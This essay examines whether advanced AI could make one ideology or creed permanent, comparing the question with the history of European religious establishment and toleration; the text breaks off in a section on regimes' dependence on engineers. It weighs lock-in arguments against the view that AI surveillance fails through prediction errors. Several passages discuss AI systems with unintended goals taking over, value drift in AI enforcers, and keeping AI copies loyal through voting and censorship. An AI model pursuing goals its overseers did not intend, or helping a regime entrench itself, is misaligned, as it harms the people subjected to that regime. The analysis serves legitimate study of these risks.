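# Could advanced AI make one ideology permanent? The arguments, and the evidence from religious toleration

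## What permanent entrenchment means, and why religious history bears on it

Value lock-in is the possibility that one set of beliefs about what is good and how people should live comes to govern a society, or the whole world, permanently. Researchers take this seriously because advanced AI might remove several of the things that have brought down regimes and creeds. The longest record of attempts at something similar comes from religion. For more than a thousand years, European states required most of their subjects to profess one faith, and many of those states later stopped doing so.

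A government with very capable AI could use it to enforce an official creed, which could be a religion, a party doctrine or a philosophy. Its systems could read every message and listen through every microphone. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that such systems could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people whose disagreement never shows in anything they say or do. Each citizen could also have an AI assistant that uses years of conversations with them to tailor its arguments for the creed. Armed drones could do the work of the police. Amodei observes that today's autocracies are limited by how cruel the people who carry out their orders are willing to be, and that an AI-run autocracy would not have this limit.

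No government has all of this yet. Surveillance is the part nearest to being available. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the money and labour needed to watch a population, and notes that democracies expand their surveillance too. If a government did have all of it, could it make a creed last, and for how long?

### What counts as lock-in

The most careful definition comes from Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the long-term future is locked in at a given moment if its outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and is much less uncertain afterwards, because only a few possibilities keep more than a trivial probability. The probability is meant to be more than one person's hunch. It is the forecast an imagined observer would make after seeing millions of civilisations like this one run their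 course, while still treating things like the weather as chance.

Suppose this observer gives twenty creeds an equal chance of ruling the world in ten thousand years. Then one alliance wins a great war, and only two of the twenty have any real chance left. That is lock-in, even though nobody knows which of the two will prevail, and even if neither is in power yet.

Global value lock-in applies the same test to the values of the powerful. Before it happens, powerful actors might adopt any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. The definition does not require ordinary people to share these values. Permanent lock-in lasts until the civilisation ends, but the definition also includes cases that end sooner, provided they last for millions of years and make a large difference to how good the future is.

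The philosopher Toby Ord defines lock-in by what people can still change. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes an unrecoverable dystopia as a world with civilisation intact but "locked into a terrible form". Finnveden and his co-authors quote his definition of lock-in, on which key aspects of the future become "almost impossible to change". Suppose a dictator could reprogram the AI police at any time but never will. That society is clearly locked in under the definition based on probability, but it is doubtful whether it is under Ord's, because the dictator can still change it.

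The probability wording seems better here. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that rulers who could change course but won't are among the central cases the term should cover. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that a definition based on ability has to specify whose abilities count, which is hard when some of the actors are AI systems built to dislike certain changes.

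One drawback of their own definition, which they admit, is that it puts a rash decision to lock in today's best guess in the same class as the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and would still listen to objections. MacAskill adds that "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction have no exact thresholds, so lock-in comes in degrees.

Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in risks, proposes a looser definition in *What is Lock-In?*, under which a feature is locked in if it stays stable, within some margin of error, over a long period. The Great Wall of China meets this definition, and the Catholic orthodoxy of medieval western Europe would too. Under the probability definition, the medieval church was at most a candidate for lock-in, because the Reformation is good evidence that alternatives had remained possible.

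### What persists, and for how long

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses "lock-in" for a situation in which "who is in power or which religions/ideologies are dominant" stays fixed indefinitely. This definition covers a ruler, a regime and a value system, which can change independently of one another.

English history shows that authority and creed can change independently. In 1534 Henry VIII replaced the pope as head of the English church but left most Catholic doctrine in place. After he died in 1547, his three children made the country Protestant, then Catholic, then Protestant again within about twelve years, though the same dynasty ruled throughout. A creed can also outlive the state that established it, as Christianity outlived the western Roman Empire.

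MacAskill thinks the persistence of values matters much more than the survival of any individual or regime, and he includes values that provide a method for revising themselves. This seems right for the long run, though people living under a tyrant may reasonably care more about whether the tyrant stays in power.

Whether a value system seems to have lasted also depends on how finely one describes it. England has had an established church almost continuously since the 1530s, but the church has lost its monopoly, and the law no longer makes anyone attend it or profess its doctrines. Entrenchment depends on that compulsion and monopoly, so the church is no longer entrenched in this sense, even though it is still established.

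Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years and the Soviet Union about seventy. Established churches have lasted much longer. The Congregational establishments of New England held for roughly two centuries, and the Church of Sweden remained the state church until 2000. Writers on AI lock-in mean something longer still. Karnofsky speaks of billions of years and counts change over millennia as ordinary instability. By this standard, a government that rules for sixty years has not locked anything in, even if it harms several generations.

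Evidence is scarcer for longer periods. AI surveillance can be studied over years and churches over centuries, but claims about anything longer rest only on arguments about mechanisms.

### Orthodoxy, toleration and belief

An established church is one that the state supports by law and may require people to join or attend. Orthodoxy is the set of beliefs that an authority requires people to profess. Heresy is a belief that the authority condemns as contrary to orthodoxy, usually held by someone who claims to share the faith. Churches often treated heresy as worse than honest unbelief. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas allowed limited toleration but set especially strict limits on tolerating heresy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*.

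The encyclopedia's analysis of toleration is stricter than everyday usage, in which the word suggests approval or at least indifference. It sets three conditions. The tolerating party must object to the belief or practice, so a king who does not care what his subjects believe is not tolerating them. The party must also have reasons for putting up with it that outweigh the objection without cancelling it. And there must be a limit past which the party stops putting up with things. A Catholic king who thinks Calvinism is false, but thinks civil war is worse, and who will not accept armed revolt, meets all three conditions.

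Under what the encyclopedia calls the permission conception, an authority lets a minority live by its beliefs on condition that the minority accepts its lower status. The standard example is the Edict of Nantes of 1598, which allowed Calvinists to live in France. In the passage that *Between Domination and Justice* reproduces, the king declares that "we have permitted and do permit" them to do so. A later king could withdraw that permission, and Louis XIV did so when he revoked the edict in 1685. Toleration between groups of roughly equal strength is less humiliating but may be no safer, because a group that becomes stronger can lose its reasons for restraint.

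Religious liberty is an equal right to believe and worship, rather than a favour. In *George Washington’s Letter to the Hebrew Congregation of Newport, Rhode Island* (1790), Washington rejected talk of toleration as "the indulgence of one class of people" and wrote instead of "inherent natural rights". He was somewhat ahead of the law, since Connecticut kept its established church until 1818 and Massachusetts until 1833.

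Toleration and liberty concern what the authority allows. Two other terms, conformity and conviction, describe what its subjects do and believe. Conformity is outward compliance, such as attending services or reciting the creed, whatever the person believes. Conviction is sincere belief. Christian defenders of toleration long argued that forcing people is pointless because only faith from inner conviction pleases God. Augustine, the North African bishop whose writings shaped the Latin church, first defended that argument but later concluded that force could help produce conviction.

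The difference matters to rulers because they can easily mistake conformity for support. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) uses the economist Timur Kuran's term "preference falsification" to describe citizens who feign loyalty while holding grievances. A government that measures compliance among such people will overestimate its support.

Ord's types of dystopia, which Formation Research summarises, divide along similar lines. In an enforced dystopia, a small group imposes a world that the rest do not want. In a desired dystopia, people mistakenly want the world they have. In a third type, people do not want their world but cannot coordinate to change it. Most people picture the enforced kind when they imagine an AI dictatorship. MacAskill thinks the desired kind is much more likely once AI can do everything humans can, because most new minds would then be artificial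 and their designers could choose those minds' preferences. A regime would not need to watch a population designed to endorse it, so a government that relies on microphones and drones may be the less durable of the two.

### How far churches are a fair comparison

In 380 the emperor Theodosius I made one form of Christianity the official faith of the Roman Empire, and by 408 Augustine was defending the use of force against schismatics. The Latin church held a near-monopoly in western Europe through the Middle Ages, until the protest Martin Luther began in 1517 split it. Rulers then enforced rival orthodoxies, and the Peace of Augsburg of 1555 let most German princes choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their territories. France tolerated its Calvinists from 1598 to 1685. The end of that toleration set off a debate across Europe about the harms and benefits of toleration, as Liberty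 Fund's *Religious Toleration* recounts, and in England the wars and revolutions between the 1640s and 1689 were partly about the same question. In 1689 Parliament let most Protestant dissenters worship openly. In the United States, the First Amendment barred a national religious establishment in 1791, and the last of the state establishments ended in 1833.

Churches are a fair comparison partly because they wanted permanence. A church that believes its creed is revealed truth has no reason to plan for another creed to replace it. Churches also policed belief, which most governments have left alone as long as people paid their taxes and kept the peace. Parish clergy and informers watched people, preachers and schoolmasters argued for the creed, and courts punished dissenters, so each part of the imagined AI state had a human counterpart. Churches tried this for centuries, in many territories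 and under different laws, which gives us a longer record than any secular ideology offers.

The comparison is weakest on enforcement. People had to carry out every order to suppress heresy, and they could be lazy, frightened, bribable or secretly sympathetic. AI may change this. Molly Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, told Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* (2026) that automated surveillance might spare governments from relying on humans whose incentives differ from their own. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) goes further, arguing that permanent loyalty would be significantly easier to secure from AI supporters, since a regime could keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies of one loyal model. For now, autocrats still depend on people to carry out coercion, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey, which is the theme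 of *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, an October 2026 article in the Journal of Democracy.

Europe was also divided into rival states, so dissenters could flee across a border, and a book banned by one prince could be printed in the next territory. Karnofsky thinks competition between societies is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. He can still imagine it ending, for instance if the first developer of advanced AI gained a lead worth several centuries of progress and became a power that no rival could challenge. Even if competition survives, Amodei warns that several AI powers could hold each other in check while each represses its own population.

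It is harder to tell whether slow communication helped religious authorities or dissenters. Bishops learned late, or never, what remote parishes believed, but heresies also travelled slowly. Faster communication did not favour the authorities when it arrived, since the printing press did a good deal to spread Protestantism. AI speeds up communication for both authorities and dissenters.

The evidence also suffers from selection bias, because histories of toleration focus on the places that became tolerant. Iran and Saudi Arabia still impose an official religion to a high degree, so other societies will not necessarily become tolerant as Europe did.

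Because of these differences, the churches' successes are better evidence about AI than their failures. Where churches succeeded with parish registers and travelling inquisitors, a state with AI could probably do at least as well. Whether such a state would also repeat their failures depends on why they failed. Poor tools may have been the cause. But if orthodoxies gave way because force cannot produce belief, or because rulers found that persecution did them too much harm, better tools might not have saved them.

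Writers on AI disagree about whether it could make an ideology permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI as capable as humans would make it feasible to preserve and enforce almost any value system for millions of years. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect control by AI to keep going wrong, because any system that predicts disloyalty must either target innocent people and anger them or miss real opponents. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes how beliefs could become entrenched without a tyrant, as AI models learn people's beliefs, feed them back and learn them again until a population settles on beliefs that may be false.

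## The view that AI could fix one value system indefinitely

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the most detailed case for permanence in *AGI and Lock-in*. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, but they don't assume anything smarter. They think the founders of an institution could then record their values without losing any detail and build AI systems that pursue those values. The institution could keep checking these systems against unchanged copies of the original record, and use the systems to hold off rivals. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and armed it, they think it could last for at least millions of years.

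Their examples include an institution that makes sure people revere a particular religion and one that keeps future decisions democratic.

### Recording a creed

Churches preserved their scriptures well but had more trouble preserving an agreed interpretation, since Luther and the pope could read the same Bible and draw different conclusions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that nobody can now determine what the Bible's writers would have thought about the moral dilemmas that new technologies create, because those writers didn't record enough of their views.

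The proposed remedy is to store minds as well as texts. If researchers learn to copy a human brain into software, the founders could leave behind copies of themselves. Otherwise, the founders could discuss difficult cases with an AI system at length and give it enough data about themselves to predict their judgments on new ones. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever it had to interpret the US Constitution.

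A computer holds such a mind as a long string of numbers, which it can copy exactly. Hardware occasionally corrupts a number, and the simplest protection is to keep several copies and use the value that most of them share. Suppose each copy of a number has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two fail, which happens about 0.03% of the time. With five, at least three must fail, which happens about 0.001% of the time. Each further pair of copies cuts the risk roughly thirtyfold, so a modest amount of extra hardware makes this kind of error extremely rare. If the copies are on different continents, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

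### Keeping the enforcers loyal

Stored values have no effect until a person or system acts on them. The alignment problem is how to make an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say nobody has solved it. But they think an institution of this kind would only have to solve a fairly easy version. Human-level AI would be enough. The institution could also use slow and expensive methods, because if it were dominant it could ban cheaper AI systems that might otherwise outcompete its own. Even an imperfect match might satisfy the founders, because their alternative is to hand power to successive generations of humans, while an AI that mostly shared their values would never have to hand it over.

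They also argue that AI might be more reliable than human officials. People always have other desires, such as for status or their own survival, which designers might be able to leave out of an AI. An institution could also test an AI in many simulated crises, and perhaps read its intentions directly from its internal computations. If alignment fails, they expect AI systems with unintended goals to end up ruling the world. That would be a disaster, and it would presumably also end the founders' creed.

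An AI that starts out loyal could still change. To be useful it has to keep learning about the world, and if its goals are mixed up with the rest of its knowledge, as people's seem to be, learning may shift them. Error correction can't prevent this kind of value drift, because the computer is working correctly.

The main safeguard is to keep an untouched copy of the original AI and start it up whenever an important or unfamiliar decision arises. This copy has had no chance to drift, and it needs to learn only what bears on the decision. Since a slanted briefing could still mislead it, the institution would start many copies, give each the facts and arguments in a different order, and let them debate before they vote. It could also periodically return AI systems with routine jobs to a tested state. Jobs that require long experience are harder to protect from drift. An AI engineer might need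 to work on a subject for years, so copies that had spent much less time on it would have to approve each new design.

Voting only works if the copies make different mistakes. Copies of one AI share its training and its weaknesses, so an argument that persuades one of them to abandon the creed will probably persuade the others, and the vote will be unanimous. Suppose a tenth of the 1% error rate comes from a flaw that all the copies share. A majority of three then errs about 0.12% of the time. A majority of five errs about 0.10% of the time, which is a hundred times more often than if the errors were independent. Adding more copies would barely help, because the shared flaw alone causes errors 0.1% of the time.

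Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recognise this. They propose majority voting to correct drift that is effectively random, and other measures for flaws that the copies share. If certain information reliably turned the copies against the founding values, the institution could redesign them. If that failed, it could use simpler AI systems to detect the information and keep it from everyone else, much as churches banned books. An institution worried enough about drift could stop philosophy, and finally technological progress. They think it more likely than not that these options would let an institution eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to.

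This seems too optimistic for a society that keeps changing. To block a dangerous idea, the censors must recognise it before it takes effect, and they can test only for situations they can simulate. The paper acknowledges that some inputs may be impossible to generate in a test, and would rely on supervision and tools for reading an AI's internal states to handle them. It also acknowledges that serious moral reflection might lead every institution to similar conclusions, whatever values it started with. In that case, a distinctive ideology could survive only if the institutions protecting it avoided such reflection.

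### Holding off rivals

Suppose the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, and AI systems do all the work it depends on. A strike or mass desertion by humans would then not hurt it. Opponents would have to actively resist, and the institution could watch for that.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider assigning one AI to watch each person all the time. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, which no state could afford for its whole population. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Even at the slowest rate, the annual cost would fall to about $400 per person after thirty years. The trend may not hold, however, because current chip designs are approaching physical limits.

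They doubt that such close surveillance would be necessary. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons that could destroy it everywhere at once, building up a rival power, or escaping into space to start one there. It might not need to police belief at all. A bishop had reason to fear heresy because the church relied on people who might come to believe it. A regime whose soldiers and officials were all loyal AI systems could let its subjects preach whatever they liked, since they would have no means of bringing it down. Such a regime could therefore keep one value system in power permanently while tolerating others. They allow for exceptions, for instance if exposure to certain ideas could corrupt the AI systems themselves.

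They don't worry much about natural disasters, citing Ord's estimate that the risk of a natural existential catastrophe is around 1 in 10,000 this century. Even the after-effects of a large asteroid, such as years of darkness, would do little harm to an AI civilisation with nuclear power. They are less sure about cybersecurity, because a hack that would be a local problem today might cause worldwide damage in a very centralised system. Alien civilisations could also be strong enough to disrupt the system, though probably not for billions of years.

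### Why earlier regimes fell

No government has lasted nearly this long, which looks like good evidence that none can. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman respond by asking whether four things that destabilised states in the past would still do so: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and rebellion.

Foreign intervention is the most obvious way for a regime to fall or change. Defeat in war ended the Third Reich, and the Aztec empire had existed for about a century when the Spanish and their native allies overthrew it. Outsiders can also cause change without invading. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government, or something close to it, would face no foreign threat. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that a large enough part of the world could create one if it wanted to.

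MacAskill thinks several powers could also reach a permanent balance if defence became much easier than attack, as it might between distant star systems. Treaties could have a similar effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes two countries that program their automated armies to obey an agreement. The agreement could then bind the countries even if both came to regret it.

New technology has often favoured new values. Farming brought people into larger groups, where hierarchy worked better than the equality of earlier societies, and people's values probably shifted to match. Changes like these would stop if civilisation ran out of important things to invent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such changes might stop mattering well before then, because a coalition with a large enough lead would stay ahead whichever values the next invention favoured.

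Most successful rebellions have needed help from inside the regime, or at least soldiers who stood by and let them happen. Loyal AI would rule out both, although the same technology might make it easier for a small group to seize power in the first place. Rebels would then have to defeat forces that consistently resisted them, which proponents of this view consider implausible if the gap in strength is wide enough.

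That leaves ageing and death, which matter because a ruler's successor may not share the ruler's beliefs. England's changes of religion after 1547 each followed the death of a monarch. In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan looks for the same pattern in twentieth-century dictatorships.

Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, with no serious internal threat to their power. Stalin's eventual successor, Nikita Khrushchev, kept the basic structure of the state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. In China, Deng Xiaoping won a brief power struggle, in effect privatised farming, and made Maoist ideology much less important in daily life. Caplan argues that totalitarianism ended because the new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth for it, not because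 it had stopped working. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good by the time the reforms began. He thinks the Soviet Union could have avoided collapse if the Politburo had considered only hardliners for the post that went to Mikhail Gorbachev.

Caplan attributes the loss of faith to contact with richer and happier countries, which senior officials were especially likely to see for themselves. A regime can keep its future leaders orthodox for a few generations by isolating itself, as North Korea has. But isolation also cuts it off from new ideas, and its neighbours eventually become strong enough to remove it. A world government would face neither problem, because there would be no other countries to compare it with or for it to fall behind.

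Caplan expected surveillance to add little to a regime's lifespan, because regimes without it were already stable under committed leaders. The person who ends such a regime is usually a party insider with hidden doubts. Caplan was more concerned about brain scans that could expose those doubts, genetic selection for obedience, and medical treatments that would keep the leader alive. Loyal AI would more directly prevent a sceptic from taking over, because a regime run by AI systems would never have to choose a successor.

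He gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. His estimate rises to 25% if the number of countries in the world falls to one, and drops to 0.1% if the number doesn't fall at all. He says these are guesses, but the 250-fold gap between the last two shows how much his worry depends on rivals disappearing.

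There is reason to be cautious about Caplan's account of succession. In *A Hard Act to Follow*, Joseph Torigian (2023) argues that Khrushchev and Deng won power through political infighting, though he agrees that both successions brought in leaders who were more open to reform. If he is right, screening candidates for orthodoxy would be harder than Caplan suggests, because the people doing the screening often take part in the infighting.

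Death may also matter less than it seems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people didn't age. Most dictators lose power to the people around them long before old age. But four years is only an average, and lock-in might take only one ruler who had already dealt with every internal rival. According to Jacob Nyrup of the University of Oslo, the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. Dictators may be older because medicine has improved, or because they have become better at holding on to power.

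### How a short rule could become a permanent one

Even a sturdy regime can be short-lived on these timescales. If it has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and its chance of surviving a thousand years is roughly 1 in 23,000. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would have to reduce its yearly risk to about 1 in 1.4 million, which nobody could achieve at the first attempt.

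MacAskill argues that leaders could stay in power indefinitely by planning only for the next period, as long as each plan is good enough to let them make a better one. For example, the leaders of a world government who are very likely to stay in power for ten years could use that time to make it very likely that they will last another twenty, then use the twenty to secure forty more, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

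He attaches no probabilities to the idea, but it requires the risks of losing power in all future periods to add up to a finite total. Suppose the risk is 10% in the first period and halves in each period after that. The risks then add up to 20%, and the chance of surviving for ever is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, which settles at about 81%. If the risk stays at 10% per period, the total grows without limit and the chance of survival shrinks towards zero.

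Even in the second case, a regime can last a very long time, because MacAskill's periods double in length. The table compares both cases with a regime whose risk stays at 1% a year.

| Time since the start | 1% risk every year | 10% risk in every period | Risk halves each period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years (1 period) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 150 years (4 periods) | 22% | 66% | 82% |
| 10,230 years (10 periods) | almost 0 | 35% | 81% |
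| 1.3 million years (17 periods) | almost 0 | 17% | 81% |

All three regimes look the same for the first decade, so a historian in year ten could not tell which would last.

The weak point is any risk that the rulers can't reduce. If a constant risk of 1 in 10,000 per year is added to the last column, the chance of surviving 10,230 years drops from 81% to about 29%, and the chance of surviving 1.3 million years is practically zero. So escape velocity works only if planning can eventually overcome every important threat, including the ones nobody has thought of. Churches had centuries to improve their defences but did not prevent the Reformation.

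If MacAskill is right, the point of no return could come long before the technology for permanent control exists, and he suggests it may already have come. The American founders wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted, in recognisable form, for more than two centuries. If the United States leads in AI and builds institutions that enforce those values, the founders will have shaped the very long-run future.

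### Immortal rulers and designed successors

MacAskill describes several other ways values might persist, some of which would not require a single central AI. One is immortality. He imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AI to imitate him closely. Copies of Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. That would have solved the problems of succession and disloyal subordinates, and without outside interference the regime might have lasted indefinitely. Rulers who expected to live longer would also have a selfish reason to plan further ahead.

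Another way to fix values is to control who comes next. People could design AI minds to endorse a regime, and they might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences, which could entrench beliefs even in a free society. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them, and MacAskill thinks the same may be true of morality. A generation that could pass on its moral views intact might end one of the main sources of moral progress, even with good intentions.

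People might also alter themselves. MacAskill gives the example of a religious zealot who chooses to become so certain of the faith that no evidence could shake it. The change would be harder to reverse if it included a wish never to undo it. Social pressure might push ordinary people to do the same, for example if their community expected them to make their hatred of some forbidden view permanent. This would be new in the history of religion. Persecutors could demand conformity but had no reliable way to produce conviction, whereas this technology would let believers fix their own convictions. It would affect the long-run future mainly if the people who used it also held power for a very long time.

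MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. The estimate could reflect a one-in-three chance that events this century settle the value of the future completely, with no change otherwise, or a partial narrowing that is certain to happen. It is his personal judgement rather than the output of a model, but it shows that he thinks most of the uncertainty will probably remain in 2100.

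### What the argument depends on

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that this kind of stability is feasible but say much less about whether it is likely. They consider their arguments about storing values and defending a dominant institution solid. They are less certain that AI systems would stay loyal, because they can't show that they have identified every source of drift. They are most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, since a society could achieve that by giving up on progress altogether. Lasting trillions of years would require space travel, and might bring encounters with aliens or unpredictable physical events. Leaving aliens aside, they still think a society that is stable for trillions of years is more likely than not to be possible, and that the arguments support giving it a probability of at least 20%.

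They note that if the world has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. Karnofsky makes a similar point: a society has to keep avoiding lock-in, while a few years under a government that wants it could be enough to bring it about. This is correct if the yearly chance stays the same. But a free society that improved its safeguards fast enough could keep lowering that chance, and might never become locked in.

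*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the problem for people choosing careers, is more sceptical and says the path to such a regime "involves multiple unlikely steps". The regime must first dominate a large part of the world and then entrench itself. MacAskill thinks dominance is fairly likely to follow from AGI, because a small lead in AI could quickly become a decisive one. He also expects whoever has that lead to try to keep it, since almost any goal is easier to promote with power. Rapid change would give even cautious leaders a reason to build surveillance and central control, if only to survive the next few decades.

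The argument depends mostly on alignment holding in situations nobody has tested, and on the absence of any outside power that could force change or offer a better example. It also requires rulers who would rather give up new knowledge than risk changing their minds, at least if learning turns out to threaten the creed. Perfect storage adds little to the argument, because churches rarely lost power by forgetting what they believed. Those who expect an AI-run orthodoxy to break down mostly dispute the premises about alignment and outside powers, pointing to errors of prediction, the regime's dependence on its engineers, and competition between states.

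## The view that an AI-run orthodoxy would still break down

A government that wants to stop dissent before it starts has to predict who will dissent, and some of its predictions will be wrong. Anastasopoulos and Lian base their case against durable AI control on this problem. A system that predicts disloyalty gives each person a score, and officials have to choose the score at which the police step in. With a low threshold, the police catch more opponents but also punish more innocent people, who then have a reason to turn against the government. With a high one, the police miss more opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and argue that better AI can shift the trade-off but never remove it.

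### Why opponents are hard to find

Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 10 million are secretly organising against the official creed, and an AI system flags suspects for the police. If the system flags people on weak evidence, it might catch 95% of the organisers and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else. The police would get a list of 950 organisers and about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred people on it would be organisers. If the system requires stronger evidence, it might catch 60% of the organisers and wrongly flag 0.01% of everyone else. The list would shrink to 600 organisers and about 1,000 innocent people, but it would miss the other 400 organisers.

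The low threshold does so badly because organisers are rare, which means the 1% error rate applies to almost the whole population. The state would also have to repeat the screening, since loyal people can become disloyal. If it screened everyone once a week and the errors were random, about 41% of the population would be falsely flagged at least once within a year. In practice, the system would probably flag many of the same people repeatedly, because the same habits and friendships would trigger it each time.

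Anastasopoulos and Lian also expect the predictions to get worse once a government relies on them. People learn which signals attract attention, so they use coded language, leave their phones at home or go back to meeting in person. A model trained on data about past dissidents then flags behaviour that current dissidents avoid. Officials also distort the data, hiding incidents when their superiors want stability and exaggerating threats when their superiors want vigilance. As a result, the ruler gets precise-looking figures based on unreliable reports.

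A study of Chinese censorship quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) found that AI censored less accurately where there had already been more censorship and repression, because frightened people stop writing what they think and leave the AI with less to learn from. The loss of accuracy was larger during crises, when people reveal their real opinions and a government most needs its censors. More data did not easily fix the problem. Newer language models learn from text written all over the world, so they may depend less on what one frightened population is willing to write.

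### Threshold whiplash

Anastasopoulos and Lian think the dilemma makes governments swing from one kind of error to the other, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". Officials tighten controls around a sensitive moment and hit too many innocent people. Anger builds until the government abruptly loosens the controls and uses propaganda to repair the damage.

Their main example is the end of China's zero-covid policy. A health code gave each person a colour, usually green, yellow or red, which could determine whether they could travel, enter public places or even leave home. The system erred on the side of catching infections, so it mistakenly sent people into quarantine, often without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022 local officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. That October, banners attacking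 the surveillance state appeared on a bridge in Beijing. In November protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no words for the censors to ban. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules. It also punished some of the protesters and tried to suppress the memory of what had happened.

This shows how brittle automated rules can be, but it is weaker evidence about predicting disloyalty. The health code's official purpose was to find infections, and the policy was also increasingly straining the economy and local administrations. The Communist Party abandoned the policy but kept its power and doctrine. Iran's government also survived, although cameras that detect women without a hijab failed to stop women defying the dress code, and millions of people joined protests in January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute its survival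 to extreme violence, which suggests that an orthodoxy can outlast the failure of its surveillance if enough people are willing to use violence to defend it.

The zero-covid protests do show that finding organisers may not be enough. Many of the people who protested in November were probably not planning anything a month earlier, so even a perfect list of organisers would have left them out. Anastasopoulos and Lian similarly say that a system tuned to identify individuals struggled against a shared frustration.

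People who hold this view also think much of AI's power over people comes from exaggerated beliefs about what it can do. Citizens who believe that a system monitors everything will censor themselves even when nobody is watching, which saves the government a lot of work. But this conformity is fragile, because fear can quickly turn into anger once people see the system make obvious mistakes and know that others have seen them too. The argument weakens as the technology improves, since a government that really can monitor nearly everything has far fewer failures to hide.

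### Could AI check every flag?

The best reply to the calibration dilemma is that the state could use a low threshold and then investigate everyone flagged before acting against them. Suppose an investigation takes an officer ten hours. Going through the low-threshold list once would keep about 560 officers busy for a year, a number a police state could easily employ, but doing it every week would take about 29,000. An AI system that could read someone's messages, compare them with travel and bank records and write a report might do the same work for a few dollars a case. Governments have an obvious reason to try this, and The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, names Russia, China, Iran, North Korea, Turkey and Belarus among the states building AI into the systems they use to control their citizens.

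The table assumes that the second check clears 99% of the innocent people on the list and keeps 95% of the organisers. The last row also assumes that a tenth of the innocent people look guilty to any system that sees the same data, perhaps because they are related to organisers.

| Method | Organisers found | Organisers missed | Innocent people punished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High threshold | 600 | 400 | about 1,000 |
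| Low threshold | 950 | 50 | about 100,000 |
| Low threshold, then AI check | about 900 | about 100 | about 1,000 |
| The same, with shared errors | about 900 | about 100 | about 11,000 |

If the two checks make independent mistakes, the government finds 50% more organisers than it would with the high threshold, while punishing about the same number of innocent people. If the checks tend to make the same mistakes, most of the reduction in wrongful punishments remains, but 11,000 of them could still cause a lot of anger. Either way, the 50 organisers whom the first check missed never reach the second, and they are probably the most careful ones.

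So the trade-off is real, but we can't infer from that how much it would hurt a government. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. This holds only if the error rate is fixed, and a second check that takes little effort can lower it a great deal. They accept that AI is useful for sorting leads before humans review them, and Chinese rules on generative AI require human review of politically sensitive functions. That keeps people in the process, but only because the government wants them there. The harder problem for the reply is that a second check can establish what someone has done more easily than what they will do after the next shock.

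How much false alarms harm a government also depends on whether anyone can hold it to account. In *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) consider it too simple to assume, as many do, that autocracies gain more from AI than democracies do because they face no institutional oversight or public accountability. Even an autocracy needs the support of some of its people, and false alarms restrain it most when they fall on those people.

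### Dependence on engineers

Even a perfect list of opponents is useless if nobody acts on it. As Lian puts it in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026), "seeing is not enforcing". A ruler's most capable subordinates are also the most dangerous, because a general who can win a war can also lead a coup. Dictators have therefore tended to appoint loyal but mediocre people and accept a badly run state.

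The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argued in Foreign Affairs in October 2026 that AI seems to offer rulers a way out of their dependence on subordinates, but creates a new dependence. Gunitsky summarises the article and adds to it in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026). A ruler can use AI either to watch subordinates more closely or to replace them.

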